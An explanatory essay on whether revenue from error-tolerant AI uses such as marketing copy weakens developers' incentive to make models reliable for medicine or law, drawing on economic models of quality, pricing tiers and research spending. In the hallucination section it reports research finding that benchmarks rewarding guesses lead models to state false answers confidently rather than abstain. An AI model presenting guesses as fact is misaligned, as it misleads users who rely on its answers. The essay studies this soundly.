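# Do error-tolerant uses of AI weaken the incentive to make it reliable?

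## The question and the ideas it depends on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. The harm a false statement does depends on how the reader uses it. A mistake in the first draft of an advertisement takes a moment to fix, but one in a prescription can kill someone. Developers often sell the same model for both kinds of use, and customers who can tolerate mistakes bring in much of the revenue. That revenue might leave developers with little reason to make their models reliable enough for medicine, law or controlling vehicles, but it might also pay for the research needed to do so.

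Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that the consumer market discourages companies from reducing hallucination. In Xing's view, users want confident answers and would drift away from a chatbot that kept admitting ignorance. Estimating how sure a model is also takes computation, which a company serving millions of cheap queries would have to pay for on every one. Tim Sanders, a vice-president at the software marketplace G2, had made a similar point more bluntly a few months earlier in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025): "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Xing expected the reverse where errors are expensive, because there a wrong output costs more than the extra computation.

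Even if Xing is right about users and costs, the conclusion applies to hospitals and law firms only if consumer business also determines what AI companies prioritize in the models those institutions buy.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the other two gave different answers, and all three were wrong. An earlier version of that paper, which attributes hallucinations to tests that reward guessing, prompted Xing's essay. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

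Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the standard example, given in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure whether an agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

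With these definitions, we can examine Xing's point about computation more closely. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to decide when to abstain, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. This takes three runs instead of one. However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that calibration needs much less computation than accuracy, though that claim doesn't establish how much computation calibration adds to each query.

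Training can teach a model to admit uncertainty without generating a second answer for comparison. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, but not for a wrong answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, mostly ones it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The premise about computation therefore looks weaker than Xing made it, at least for abstention. The premise about users looks stronger, because a chatbot that declined more than half of such questions and got most of the others wrong would be hard to sell.

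### Why a low error rate is not a guarantee

A guarantee is a bound on failure that holds under stated conditions, established by proof or statistical argument. A good average score is not a guarantee, because the errors may be concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose 4% of the dosing questions put to a model concern small children, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its average error rate is 2%, but a children's hospital that asked only about small children would see an error rate of 50%.

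Averages also mix trivial errors with terrible ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. They note that aviation regulators instead use a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Confirming that a failure rate is low takes many tests. If a system fails once in a thousand uses, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 2,995 tests. The documentation of `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives the same number as the sample needed for 95% confidence in 99.9% reliability, with no failures allowed. By the same arithmetic, confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

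Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes how to put a statistical guarantee on a language model's error rate. The user runs the model on a sample of cases with known answers, scores each output for how trustworthy it seems, and picks a cut-off score. The model then answers only above the cut-off and abstains below it. If new cases resemble the sample, the error rate among the answers given stays under a target, with a confidence that the user chooses (90% in Kotte's experiments).

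Such a guarantee requires the model to abstain on a minimum share of cases. If the model errs at rate μ and the target is α, even a filter that removes only wrong answers must remove a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases to meet the target. For a model that errs 24% of the time and a target of 10%, that is 15.6% of cases. Going from 2% to 0.1% would take only 1.9%. These figures are minimums because the formula assumes a score that picks out wrong answers perfectly, whereas Kotte found average confidence of 74–97% on tasks where the actual error ran from 3% to 80%. The condition about resemblance matters just as much. When Kotte moved a fixed cut-off from one set of data to another on which the model's error exceeded the target, the guarantee failed in 14 of 16 trials.

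### What an error costs

The expected loss from one use of a model is

**L = p × u × C + v**

where *p* is the probability of an error, *u* the chance that the error goes uncaught, *C* the error cost (the loss from acting on a wrong output, whoever bears it) and *v* the verification cost (the time or money needed to find out whether the output is right). The time spent repairing errors that someone does catch can go into *v*.

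Take the same 2% error rate in two settings. The dollar figures here are invented for illustration.

| | Marketing draft | Drug dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error probability, *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Chance an error goes uncaught, *u* | 10% | 48% |
| Error cost, *C* | $50 | $20,000 |
| Verification cost, *v* | $1 | $5 |
| Expected loss per use | $1.10 | $197 |
| Saving if *p* falls to 1% | $0.05 | $96 |

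The last row bears on incentives. Halving the error rate is worth five cents to the copywriter and $96 to the hospital, so a developer who listens mainly to copywriters will hear very little demand for it.

Two of the medical figures, the 2% and the 48%, have some basis in hospital studies. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, 2% of the ward-round records that ChatGPT drafted for poisoning patients contained errors with potential for high harm, against 0.8% of those that physicians wrote. (These are 5 and 2 records out of 256, so the rates are rough.) The 48% comes from *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), in which six pharmacists reviewed 40 complicated patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors. Working alone, the pharmacists caught 46% of all the problems and 52% of the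 wrong doses, so they missed 48% of the wrong doses. With an AI assistant they caught 61% of all the problems, a difference that was not statistically significant, but only 43% of the wrong doses. If reviewers miss the other 57%, the expected loss in the table rises to $233.

Whether to check at all depends on the same quantities. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for chains of AI agents that a stricter check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the loss it prevents. Reading the marketing draft for errors costs $1 and prevents 90 cents of expected loss, so the copywriter might reasonably skip it or read only for style. The pharmacist's check costs $5 and prevents $208 of expected loss, so it is worth doing.

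A second model can check the output, but it may miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI reviewers' pooled findings matched only 56.7% of the errors the experimenter had planted, which would leave *u* at around 43%. The value of *u* also tends to rise with *v*. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a machine's output when it is harder for them to confirm, so the hardest outputs to check are likely to be the ones they accept unchecked.

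Long tasks change *p* itself. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows how errors accumulate over a chain of steps when any undetected error spoils the result. With an independent 2% chance of error at each step, a 50-step task fails 64% of the time. A copywriter would never notice that error rate in a single draft, but it makes an unattended agent close to useless.

The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold for high-stakes uses, those in which an uncaught error causes large or irreversible loss. It assumes that one disaster is as bad as many small errors with the same total loss, and that *p* is known. A hospital or an airline may reject the first assumption and be unable to rely on the second, so it might pay much more for a guarantee than the expected loss alone would justify.

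### Why a use can look tolerant of errors

Sometimes the stakes are low. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI tools for writing marketing copy, told Fortune in 2023 that hallucinations were "actually an added bonus", because they gave customers ideas they would never have had otherwise. Such customers have no use for a smaller *p* and might even dislike it.

In other uses an error could do damage, but someone can find it quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short bursts of code, where people can verify an output in seconds. How easy the check is depends on the person as well as the task. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, places uses on two axes, cost of error and cost of validation, and finds that code generation can fall anywhere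 on them, because an experienced programmer who could have written the code will spot most mistakes, while a novice building a safety-critical system will not. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, similarly advise biologists to decide how much checking to do based on how verifiable the output is, how expert the user is and how bad a mistake would be.

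Unlike Jasper's customers, buyers who check cheaply still gain from reliability, because it saves them the checking. Suppose a programmer spends $10 of time reviewing each piece of AI-written code, the review catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. At an error rate of 2%, the review is worth doing. Below about 0.56%, it costs more than it saves, and the programmer can stop. This gives the programmer a reason to pay for a better model, but they need trustworthy evidence of its error rate before they stop reviewing.

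A use can also look tolerant because someone other than the buyer bears the loss. *C* is then large, but the buyer doesn't count it. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists cases such as Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer, and OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition system that inserted fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. Axios gives another example, a Chicago Sun-Times supplement that recommended nonexistent books to readers. Catalini and colleagues expect more of this as AI agents take on work that people cannot practically verify, since a firm that deploys them unchecked keeps the gains and passes much of the risk to others.

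An error-tolerant use is one in which errors do little harm, or in which someone can easily catch them before they do harm. Uses in which others bear the loss are not error-tolerant in this sense. Sales figures look the same in all these cases, because the customer pays and does not complain. When others bear the loss, liability would change a buyer's demand by putting *C* back into the buyer's calculation, while a different set of customers might not change the demand at all.

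### What the customer mix could do

The customer mix is how demand is split between error-tolerant and high-stakes uses. It could affect reliability through dilution, crowding out or spillover, and more than one of these could happen in the same company. A fall in error rates over the years is weak evidence by itself, because the question is how fast they would have fallen with a different customer mix.

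Dilution occurs when a shared product is less reliable because most of its buyers will not pay for more reliability. The clearest evidence of it would be that a developer knows how to cut errors but leaves the method out of its general model because casual users dislike slower or more hesitant answers. Evidence against it would be that hospitals and banks can buy a more expensive model, or a setting, that makes fewer errors and abstains more often, since copywriters and other users who tolerate errors would then not be lowering the reliability available to them.

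Crowding out is the diversion of scarce researchers and computing power to work that pays better than reliability. Evidence of it can be found in budgets and staffing, but it is easy to misread, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing budget can still be more money every year. If reliability projects stalled for lack of chips or people while consumer products got both, that would be much stronger evidence. Spending on reliability that grew in step with consumer revenue would be evidence against crowding out.

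Spillover occurs when work paid for by error-tolerant uses also makes AI more reliable in high-stakes ones. Programming is a natural place to look for its source, because of the effort programmers save when they can stop reviewing AI-written code. With spillover, training aimed at code or chat would also reduce errors on medical or legal tests, without any hospital or law firm paying for the improvement. If coding scores rise while error rates and calibration on medical questions stay the same, the benefit is not carrying over. Spillover could also be partial, with average error rates in medicine falling every year but still no bound on failure that a regulator would accept.

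## Economic models of one product sold to both kinds of customer

The usual economic argument for dilution goes back to Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). Spence considered a seller with one product and one price. If the seller improves the product, the price can rise only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying. Other buyers may value the improvement far more, but the seller can't collect the difference, so it has no reason to take it into account.

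Imagine that nine casual users and one hospital would each pay $20 for an AI service as it stands. Making it more reliable would cost the developer $50, and the improvement would be worth $1 to each casual user and $100 to the hospital. That is $109 of value for $50, but the developer's choices look like this:

| Developer's choice | Revenue | Cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't improve, charge all ten $20 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
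| Improve, charge all ten $21 | $210 | $50 | $160 |
| Improve, charge $120 and keep only the hospital | $120 | $50 | $70 |
| Improve, sell the old version at $20 and the new one at $120 | $300 | $50 | $250 |

With one product, the developer does best to leave it alone. With two versions, the improvement pays for itself.

The single-price result depends on the numbers. If two of the ten customers were hospitals, the developer would still not invest, but if three were, it would earn more by improving the product, charging $120 and dropping the casual users, for a net $310. The total number of customers also matters. With ninety casual users and ten hospitals, an extra dollar from everyone brings in $100, so the developer makes the $50 improvement even at a single price. Many users who each care very little about reliability can therefore pay for a large improvement if its cost is one-time.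 If the improvement instead cost $5 for every user served, as extra computation on each query might, no number of casual users paying $1 more would cover it. Xing's concern about the cost of estimating uncertainty is about this kind of recurring cost.

The developer's incentive to improve reliability also depends on who the marginal buyer is. A high-stakes customer who refuses to buy can give the developer more reason to improve than one who buys and complains. Suppose an improvement costs $25 and the hospital won't buy the service without it. The improvement would raise revenue from $180 to $210, because the developer would gain the hospital as a customer and earn nine extra dollars from the others. If the hospital were buying anyway, the same improvement would bring in only $10, which is less than it costs.

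The example counts each customer once. Sibly (2007) notes that most work on quality since Spence makes the same assumption. But AI developers usually bill businesses by the token (a piece of text, often part of a word), so a hospital chain can bring in as much revenue as thousands of casual users. Counting customers may therefore understate the chain's importance to the developer.

### When customers cannot see the checking

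Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which customers cannot see the seller's work on reliability. The sellers, which they call AI agents, buy answers from a developer's model, check them and resell them, as a legal research service running on a general-purpose model might. Each developer's model has a fixed fee and a fixed hallucination rate, and nobody does research to improve the models.

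There are two types of user. High-stakes users gain more from a correct answer than casual users do, and lose more from a hallucination. A reseller posts a price and says which model it uses, and then decides in each period how much effort *e* to put into checking. Checking lowers the hallucination rate from the model's baseline, *h*₀, to

**h = h₀ · exp(−βe)**

where *β* measures how well checking works. At the value Iyidogan and Ozkes use, 0.7, each unit of effort removes about half of the hallucinations that remain. The cost of effort, *c(e)*, climbs faster and faster.

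A user who gets a hallucination notices it and leaves for good. This is the only thing that keeps the reseller checking. By skipping the work for one period it would save *c(e)*, but its chance of losing the customer would go up from *h* to *h*₀. It has no reason to skip as long as

**c(e) ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V**

where *V* is the profit it expects from keeping the customer, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much next period's money counts relative to today's.

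The reseller must therefore have some profit to lose. Even in a perfectly competitive market, the price can't fall to cost, because a reseller that earned nothing from its customers wouldn't mind losing them. Competition pushes it down only as far as

**price = k + c(e) × (1 + R), with R = [1 − δ(1 − h)] / [δ(h₀ − h)]**

where *k* is the developer's fee per answer and *c(e) × R* is the profit that makes checking worth the reseller's while.

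If future custom has no value (*δ* = 0), the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and so is effort. Users would know that any promise of checking was empty and would not pay for checking. Resellers could still compete on their choice of model, which users can see, and the customer mix would still have some influence on that choice. In the paper's example, resellers would choose the cleaner and more expensive of two models once high-stakes users made up more than about 10% of demand.

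When future business does have value, competing resellers offer the contract that gives the average user the most over the whole relationship. A larger high-stakes share raises what the average user gains from a correct answer and loses from a wrong one, so more checking is worth its price. The paper's main result is therefore that effort rises with the high-stakes share. Unlike Spence's seller, who considered only the marginal buyer, these resellers consider the average buyer, and the marginal buyer matters only when the price is high enough to drive that buyer away.

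In the numerical example, a casual user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a hallucination, and a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. Effort costs *e*²/8 and *δ* is 0.95. Model A hallucinates 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer. Model B hallucinates 13% of the time and costs 0.30. Iyidogan and Ozkes find that resellers switch from A to B when the high-stakes share reaches about 26%. Solving their equations at other shares as well gives:

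| High-stakes share | Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0% | A | 0.88 | 10.8% | 0.31 |
| 10% | A | 1.11 | 9.2% | 0.41 |
| Just under 26% | A | 1.42 | 7.4% | 0.56 |
| Just over 26% | B | 0.97 | 6.6% | 0.64 |
| About 57% and above | B | 1.46 | 4.7% | 0.88 |

Effort drops by a third when the reseller switches to the cleaner model, because that model needs less checking. The theorem that effort always rises therefore holds only while the reseller keeps the same model. The hallucination rate falls throughout, even at the switch.

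Iyidogan and Ozkes report that effort levels off at about 1.97 and incorrectly put the hallucination rate there below 2%. Their formula gives about 5% for model A (0.20 × exp(−0.7 × 1.97)) and about 3% for model B. A reseller would need an effort of about 3.3 with model A or 2.7 with model B to get below 2%.

With model A, effort levels off at 1.97, where the price is about 0.87, the value of an answer to a casual user. At any hallucination rate below 19%, casual users are the closest to leaving, and more checking would price them out of a contract that has to keep both groups. With model B, effort levels off at 1.46, and even a market made up almost entirely of high-stakes users gets a hallucination rate no lower than 4.7% as long as a few casual users share the contract. Casual users therefore dilute the incentive to improve reliability, even though the economic model's main result is that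 high-stakes customers raise reliability.

Two assumptions fit hospitals badly. The first is that a user leaves for good after one hallucination, so each user suffers at most one. Better checking then mostly postpones the harm instead of preventing it, for a user who values the future almost as much as the present. In the formula for how effort responds to the customer mix, the difference in what the two groups gain from correct answers has full weight, while the difference in what they lose from hallucinations has a weight of only 5%. More than four-fifths of the effect in the example therefore comes from high-stakes users gaining more from correct answers, rather than losing more from hallucinations.

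The other assumption is that users notice every hallucination, though even the pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' study missed about half of the wrong doses. Where errors are harder to catch, reputation gives a reseller less reason to check for them. If users noticed only half of the hallucinations, a reseller that skimped on checking would run half the risk of losing customers, and the price needed to sustain the effort in the last row of the table would rise from 0.88 to 1.05, which is more than casual users would pay.

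When the high-stakes share exceeds 26%, resellers pay six times as much per answer for model B, which hallucinates 13% of the time, as for a model that hallucinates 20% of the time. That revenue would appeal to a developer that could build model B, but the economic model doesn't show whether the developer would spend its research money on building it. Answering that question would require a model of research direction.

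### What changes with more than one version

Iyidogan and Ozkes consider only markets in which a single contract serves everyone, but their own numbers make it hard to see why such a contract would last. If 10% of users are high-stakes, everyone gets a 9.2% hallucination rate at a price of 0.41. A reseller could offer a second contract that uses model B with an effort of 1.91, is priced at 1.17 and cuts the rate to 3.4%. High-stakes users would much prefer this contract, which is worth 16.8 to them over the whole relationship, against 10.1 for the shared one. Casual users would not buy it at that price. A contract priced at 0.31 with a rate of 10.8% would leave them slightly better off than the shared one. Once the two separate contracts existed, the reliability that high-stakes users such as hospitals got would no longer depend on the number of casual users.

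Competing resellers would have good reason to split the market in this way. A monopolist has a further problem, which Mussa and Rosen (1978) analysed in *Monopoly and Product Quality*. The monopolist can't tell its customers apart, so it has to offer them all the same menu and let them choose, and a hospital may decide that the cheap version is good enough. The seller therefore makes the cheap version worse, even though casual users would pay for a better one. It earns a little less from them but can charge the hospital more for the good version.

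For two groups, the quality *q* of the cheap version satisfies

**C′(q) = θ₁ − (n₂/n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁)**

where *C′(q)* is the cost of a little more quality, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are what a casual user and a hospital would pay for it, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of each. Let *C(q)* be *q*²/2, with *θ*₁ = 2 and *θ*₂ = 6. With nine casual users to each hospital, the casual users get a quality of 1.56, where a competitive market would have given them 2. If hospitals were as numerous as casual users, the seller would not serve casual users at all. The hospital gets a quality of 6 either way, the same as in a competitive market. So with a menu, the customer mix does affect quality, but it is the casual users who suffer from the presence of the hospital.

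That would rule out dilution if quality always cost money per unit sold, as Mussa and Rosen assume. Extra computation on each answer does, but a developer pays to train a better model only once and can then serve any number of customers. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, model this second case, in which a seller pays to develop the best version and then makes worse ones from it at no cost, the way a software company switches off features for its basic plan.

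Under these conditions the monopolist spends too little on the best version, for a reason similar to Spence's. Many kinds of buyer share the top tier and pay the same price. If the seller improves the top version, it can raise that price only by what the improvement is worth to the least keen buyer in the tier. Dall'Ara and Sartori show that, within limits, changes in how much the keener buyers value quality do not affect what the seller develops. A hospital that shares a premium tier with programmers may then get only the reliability that the programmers, who are less demanding, will pay for. But if a few buyers valued reliability far more than everyone else in the tier, the seller would do better to split the tier again and charge them separately.

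Even so, a seller that can offer different versions develops a better top version than one that cannot, unless it would sell everyone the same version anyway. Having more customers also improves the top version, because they share its cost, as the ninety casual users did in the example above.

Competition has the opposite effect in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, where rival firms first invest and then compete on price. Firms cannot charge for quality that a rival can match, so the leader earns money only on the quality it offers beyond its rivals'. Whenever two or more firms are active, the best quality on the market is lower than a monopolist's would be. Casual users may benefit from this, but hospitals may not. The result may not apply to AI companies, because each firm in the model invests only once, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and can regain a lost lead.

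### How well today's tiers separate customers

AI developers offer menus of models at different prices. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a documentation page from late 2026, lists prices per million tokens from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with Claude Haiku 5.5 to $8 and $40 with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Some customers pay a lot for better answers. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

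Customers can also choose how much computation to buy from a given model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. According to OpenAI, the rate per token is the same at every level unless otherwise noted, so more effort costs more only because it uses more tokens. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented a similar setting, added to Claude Opus 5, as a way to balance cost against capability. Economic theory recommends something close to this. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) extends the Mussa–Rosen approach to users who differ in how much they value accuracy, and finds that the seller should offer a menu of token and customisation packages. In a revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the best contract has buyers commit to an amount of spending, which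 they allocate as they like among tokens priced at cost.

Developers choose the default, and a default chosen for the average customer could again dilute the incentive to make AI reliable. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) show in *Keep, Customize, or Exit* that the default changes what users get only if they value the convenience of not customising. That is true of many chatbot users, but probably not of a hospital with its own engineers.

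So a hospital can pay for more computation per answer without waiting for casual users to want it too, but it is less clear how much more reliable the answers will be. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, contains factual questions in fields that include health and law. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. At high effort Claude Fable 5.2 got 77% right and scored 64, which implies that 13% of its answers were wrong. At maximum effort it got 79% right and scored 67, so 12% were wrong. In an earlier edition, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. These results suggest that paying for more effort does little to reduce hallucinations on questions of recall, though longer reasoning may well do more for a diagnosis or a contract.

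Switching models makes a much larger difference. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer. This rate was 4% for two Gemini 4 models, so at most about 4% of all their answers were wrong. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate above 50%. A buyer who needs to avoid false statements can therefore already choose a model that makes few of them, which counts against the simplest version of dilution. The buyer may have to accept fewer right answers, however. The lowest rate in the earlier edition was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably avoided errors by declining to answer most questions.

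Products for particular professions are weaker evidence of separation than they look. OpenAI lists a legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as the general model, so it doesn't currently look like a premium tier in which law firms pay for extra reliability that casual users wouldn't pay for. The price may be temporary, since OpenAI's notes on the legal configuration mention promotional pricing until at least the end of 2026.

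Mussa and Rosen assume that customers can see the quality of what they are buying. When customers can't, reliability is harder to sell as a separate tier. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a market of this kind, in which an unreliable seller can make the same claims as a reliable one at no cost. Buyers then have to treat the two alike, and spending on reliability earns no return. Testing and reputation can fix this, but only if a false claim costs more to maintain than it earns. A hospital can find out in an afternoon whether a more expensive model writes better discharge summaries, but confirming a very low error rate takes thousands of tests. A developer that had achieved such a rate would struggle to charge for it until someone had run those tests.

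## Economic models of where research money goes

Research, unlike checking each answer, is a one-time cost. Suppose a project that halves a model's errors on drug doses would cost $10 million, and that each of 1,000 hospitals would pay $15,000 more for the improved model. The project would bring in $15 million and pay for itself. If a hundred million casual users then signed up, hospitals would go from being all of the developer's customers to 0.001% of them, but they would still pay the extra $15 million. The resellers in Iyidogan and Ozkes's economic model would check each answer less if the high-stakes share fell like this. But a developer that can charge hospitals separately can choose research projects by how much hospitals would pay in total, whatever share of its customers they are.

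The casual users could still affect the project. Their payments might help fund it, or serving them might be a more profitable use of the same researchers.

### Research and market size

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that steer profit-seeking inventors. The market size effect draws them towards inventions for abundant inputs, such as a common type of worker, because more of the input is available to use the invention. The price effect draws them towards inventions for scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs sell for more. The market size effect is stronger when the abundant input can easily replace the scarce one, and the price effect is stronger when it can't.

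If we apply this to AI, casual use is the abundant side, so the market size effect draws research towards it. But because advertising copy is a very poor substitute for a diagnosis, medical work that AI cannot do reliably becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes copy cheaper. The reward for making AI reliable enough to do that work then grows. On this reading, a boom in casual use would eventually push research towards high-stakes uses. This depends on medical prices responding to scarcity, however, and many governments and insurers hold those prices down.

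In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) measured the market size effect in the drug industry. The effect is hard to measure because better drugs also enlarge their own markets, so sales and innovation rise together whichever came first. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used the ageing of the American baby boom, which shrank the markets for drugs that young people take and enlarged those for the middle-aged, regardless of drug innovation. They found that a 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

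That figure is so large because the potential market counts only changes in population and income. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. Market size here depends on how much buyers are willing to pay as well as how many there are, so a few thousand hospitals could be a large market.

In the paper's theoretical model, annual research spending on drug *j* is

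**z = π − r/δ**

or zero if that is negative. *π* is the yearly profit from owning the best drug of that type, *r* is the interest rate, and *δ* is the rate of discoveries per dollar of research. A market with too little profit gets no research at all. Sales of other drugs don't appear anywhere in the formula, so a boom in acne treatments leaves research on heart disease unchanged. This follows from two assumptions: any firm can start a research project, and a dollar buys the same amount of research however much is going on elsewhere.

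Research may respond less to market size in AI than in drugs. Drug buyers can rely on regulators' approval as evidence that a drug works, while an AI developer may have no comparable way to prove that its model is reliable. But drug companies adjusted their research to changes in market size that they could foresee 10 to 20 years ahead. An AI developer that expects hospitals to become important customers may likewise start work long before they bring in much revenue, so today's customer mix could be a poor guide to today's research.

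Another difference between drugs and AI is that drug research for one market rarely helps another, while work on a general AI model could help many kinds of user at once. Acemoglu and Linn mention an exception, Viagra, which came by accident out of research on high blood pressure and angina.

### When casual revenue crowds reliability out

Whether a boom in casual use takes resources away from reliability depends on the assumption that research always costs the same. A simple example shows why. Suppose a developer assigns *x* units of research to consumer features and *y* units to reliability, where a unit is one researcher with the computing power they need. The consumer work earns 2*A*√*x* and the reliability work earns 2*B*√*y*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The developer does best when the last unit earns the same in both places. If it has a fixed total of *K* units,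 then

**y = K × B² / (A² + B²)**

and reliability research shrinks whenever consumer features become more profitable. That is crowding out. If the developer can instead hire as many units as it likes at a price *w*, it keeps hiring until the last unit earns its price, which gives

**y = (B/w)²**

Here *A* has dropped out, as sales of acne treatments did above.

Suppose *A* and *B* are both 10, the price is 1, and the developer can at first afford only 50 units. Then a consumer product becomes popular and *A* triples.

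| Situation | Consumer units | Reliability units | Reliability share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the boom, 50 units | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| After, still 50 units | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| After, 250 units | 225 | 25 | 10% |
| After, no limit, price still 1 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After, no limit, price rises to 3 | 100 | 11 | 10% |

After the boom, reliability's share of research falls to 10% in every case, but the amount of reliability research ranges from one-fifth to four times its old level.

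The fourth row is the best case for the view that revenue from casual uses pays for reliability. Before the boom, the developer wanted to do more reliability research than it could afford, and the boom brought in the money, either as revenue or from investors. The last row shows why ample capital may not be enough. If every developer has a booming consumer product and bids for the same few researchers and chips, the extra money mostly raises their price. In this example, any price above 2 leaves less reliability research than before the boom. Crowding out should therefore be worst when demand rises suddenly, and should ease as universities train more researchers and manufacturers build more chips.

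The calculation also treats consumer work and reliability work as separate. If casual users value reliability, a boom in casual use raises *B* along with *A*, and reliability research can grow even with a fixed number of researchers. How much casual users value reliability depends on which aspect of it the research improves.

### What reliability is worth to each kind of user

AI models often answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents this by placing tasks along a line. The AI model has the right answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length, which Gans calls coverage. Between two points, it estimates from the answers at the nearest points, and its expected squared error, *σ*², is largest midway between them. More data, more computing power or better retrieval all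 raise *λ*.

A user who relies on the model for a task gets

**1 − σ²/q**

where 1 is the value of a perfect answer to that user and 0 is the value of doing without AI. The user's error tolerance, *q*, is high when mistakes cost little or the user can check cheaply, and low in high-stakes uses.

Users meet more errors than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. When the points are scattered randomly, this effect doubles the average error a user meets, to 1/(3*λ*). A user who can't tell which tasks fall in a long gap must judge the model by this average. The expected value of relying on the model is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* = 3*λq*, so the user adopts it only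 if *R* is at least 1.

The table gives the model's value to a casual user with *q* = 1 and a high-stakes user with *q* = 0.1. The columns for users who can see reliability come from Gans's formula for someone who knows *σ*² for each task in advance and doesn't use AI when *σ*² exceeds *q*.

| Coverage, *λ* | Casual, can't see reliability | Casual, can see it | High-stakes, can't see reliability | High-stakes, can see it |
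| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Doubling coverage from 1 to 2 raises the model's value to the casual user from 0.67 to 0.83. It does nothing for a high-stakes user who can't see reliability, because *R* rises only from 0.3 to 0.6 and the user still won't adopt. A developer with only such customers would earn nothing from better coverage until *λ* passed 3.3, and might give up before then. This is a strong argument for spillover, because casual users would pay for improvements until high-stakes users could start buying the model. After that, high-stakes users have the most to gain from better coverage. At *λ* = 4, a small increase is worth ten times as much to the high-stakes user as to the casual one, relative to the value of a perfect answer to each.

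Casual users will pay for fewer errors but have almost no reason to pay for better calibration, which would show them where the errors are. At *λ* = 1, a high-stakes user who could see the model's reliability would use it for about a fifth of tasks and gain 0.11 on average across all tasks. Without that information, which is what they need most while coverage is low, the model is useless to them. The casual user gains only 0.01 from the information because nearly every answer is already good enough.

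Xing reached a similar conclusion by assuming that users dislike a chatbot that admits ignorance, whereas Gans assumes only that users can tolerate mistakes. However, the figures are based on the assumption that the model's reliability is known perfectly, and a noisy confidence score would be worth less.

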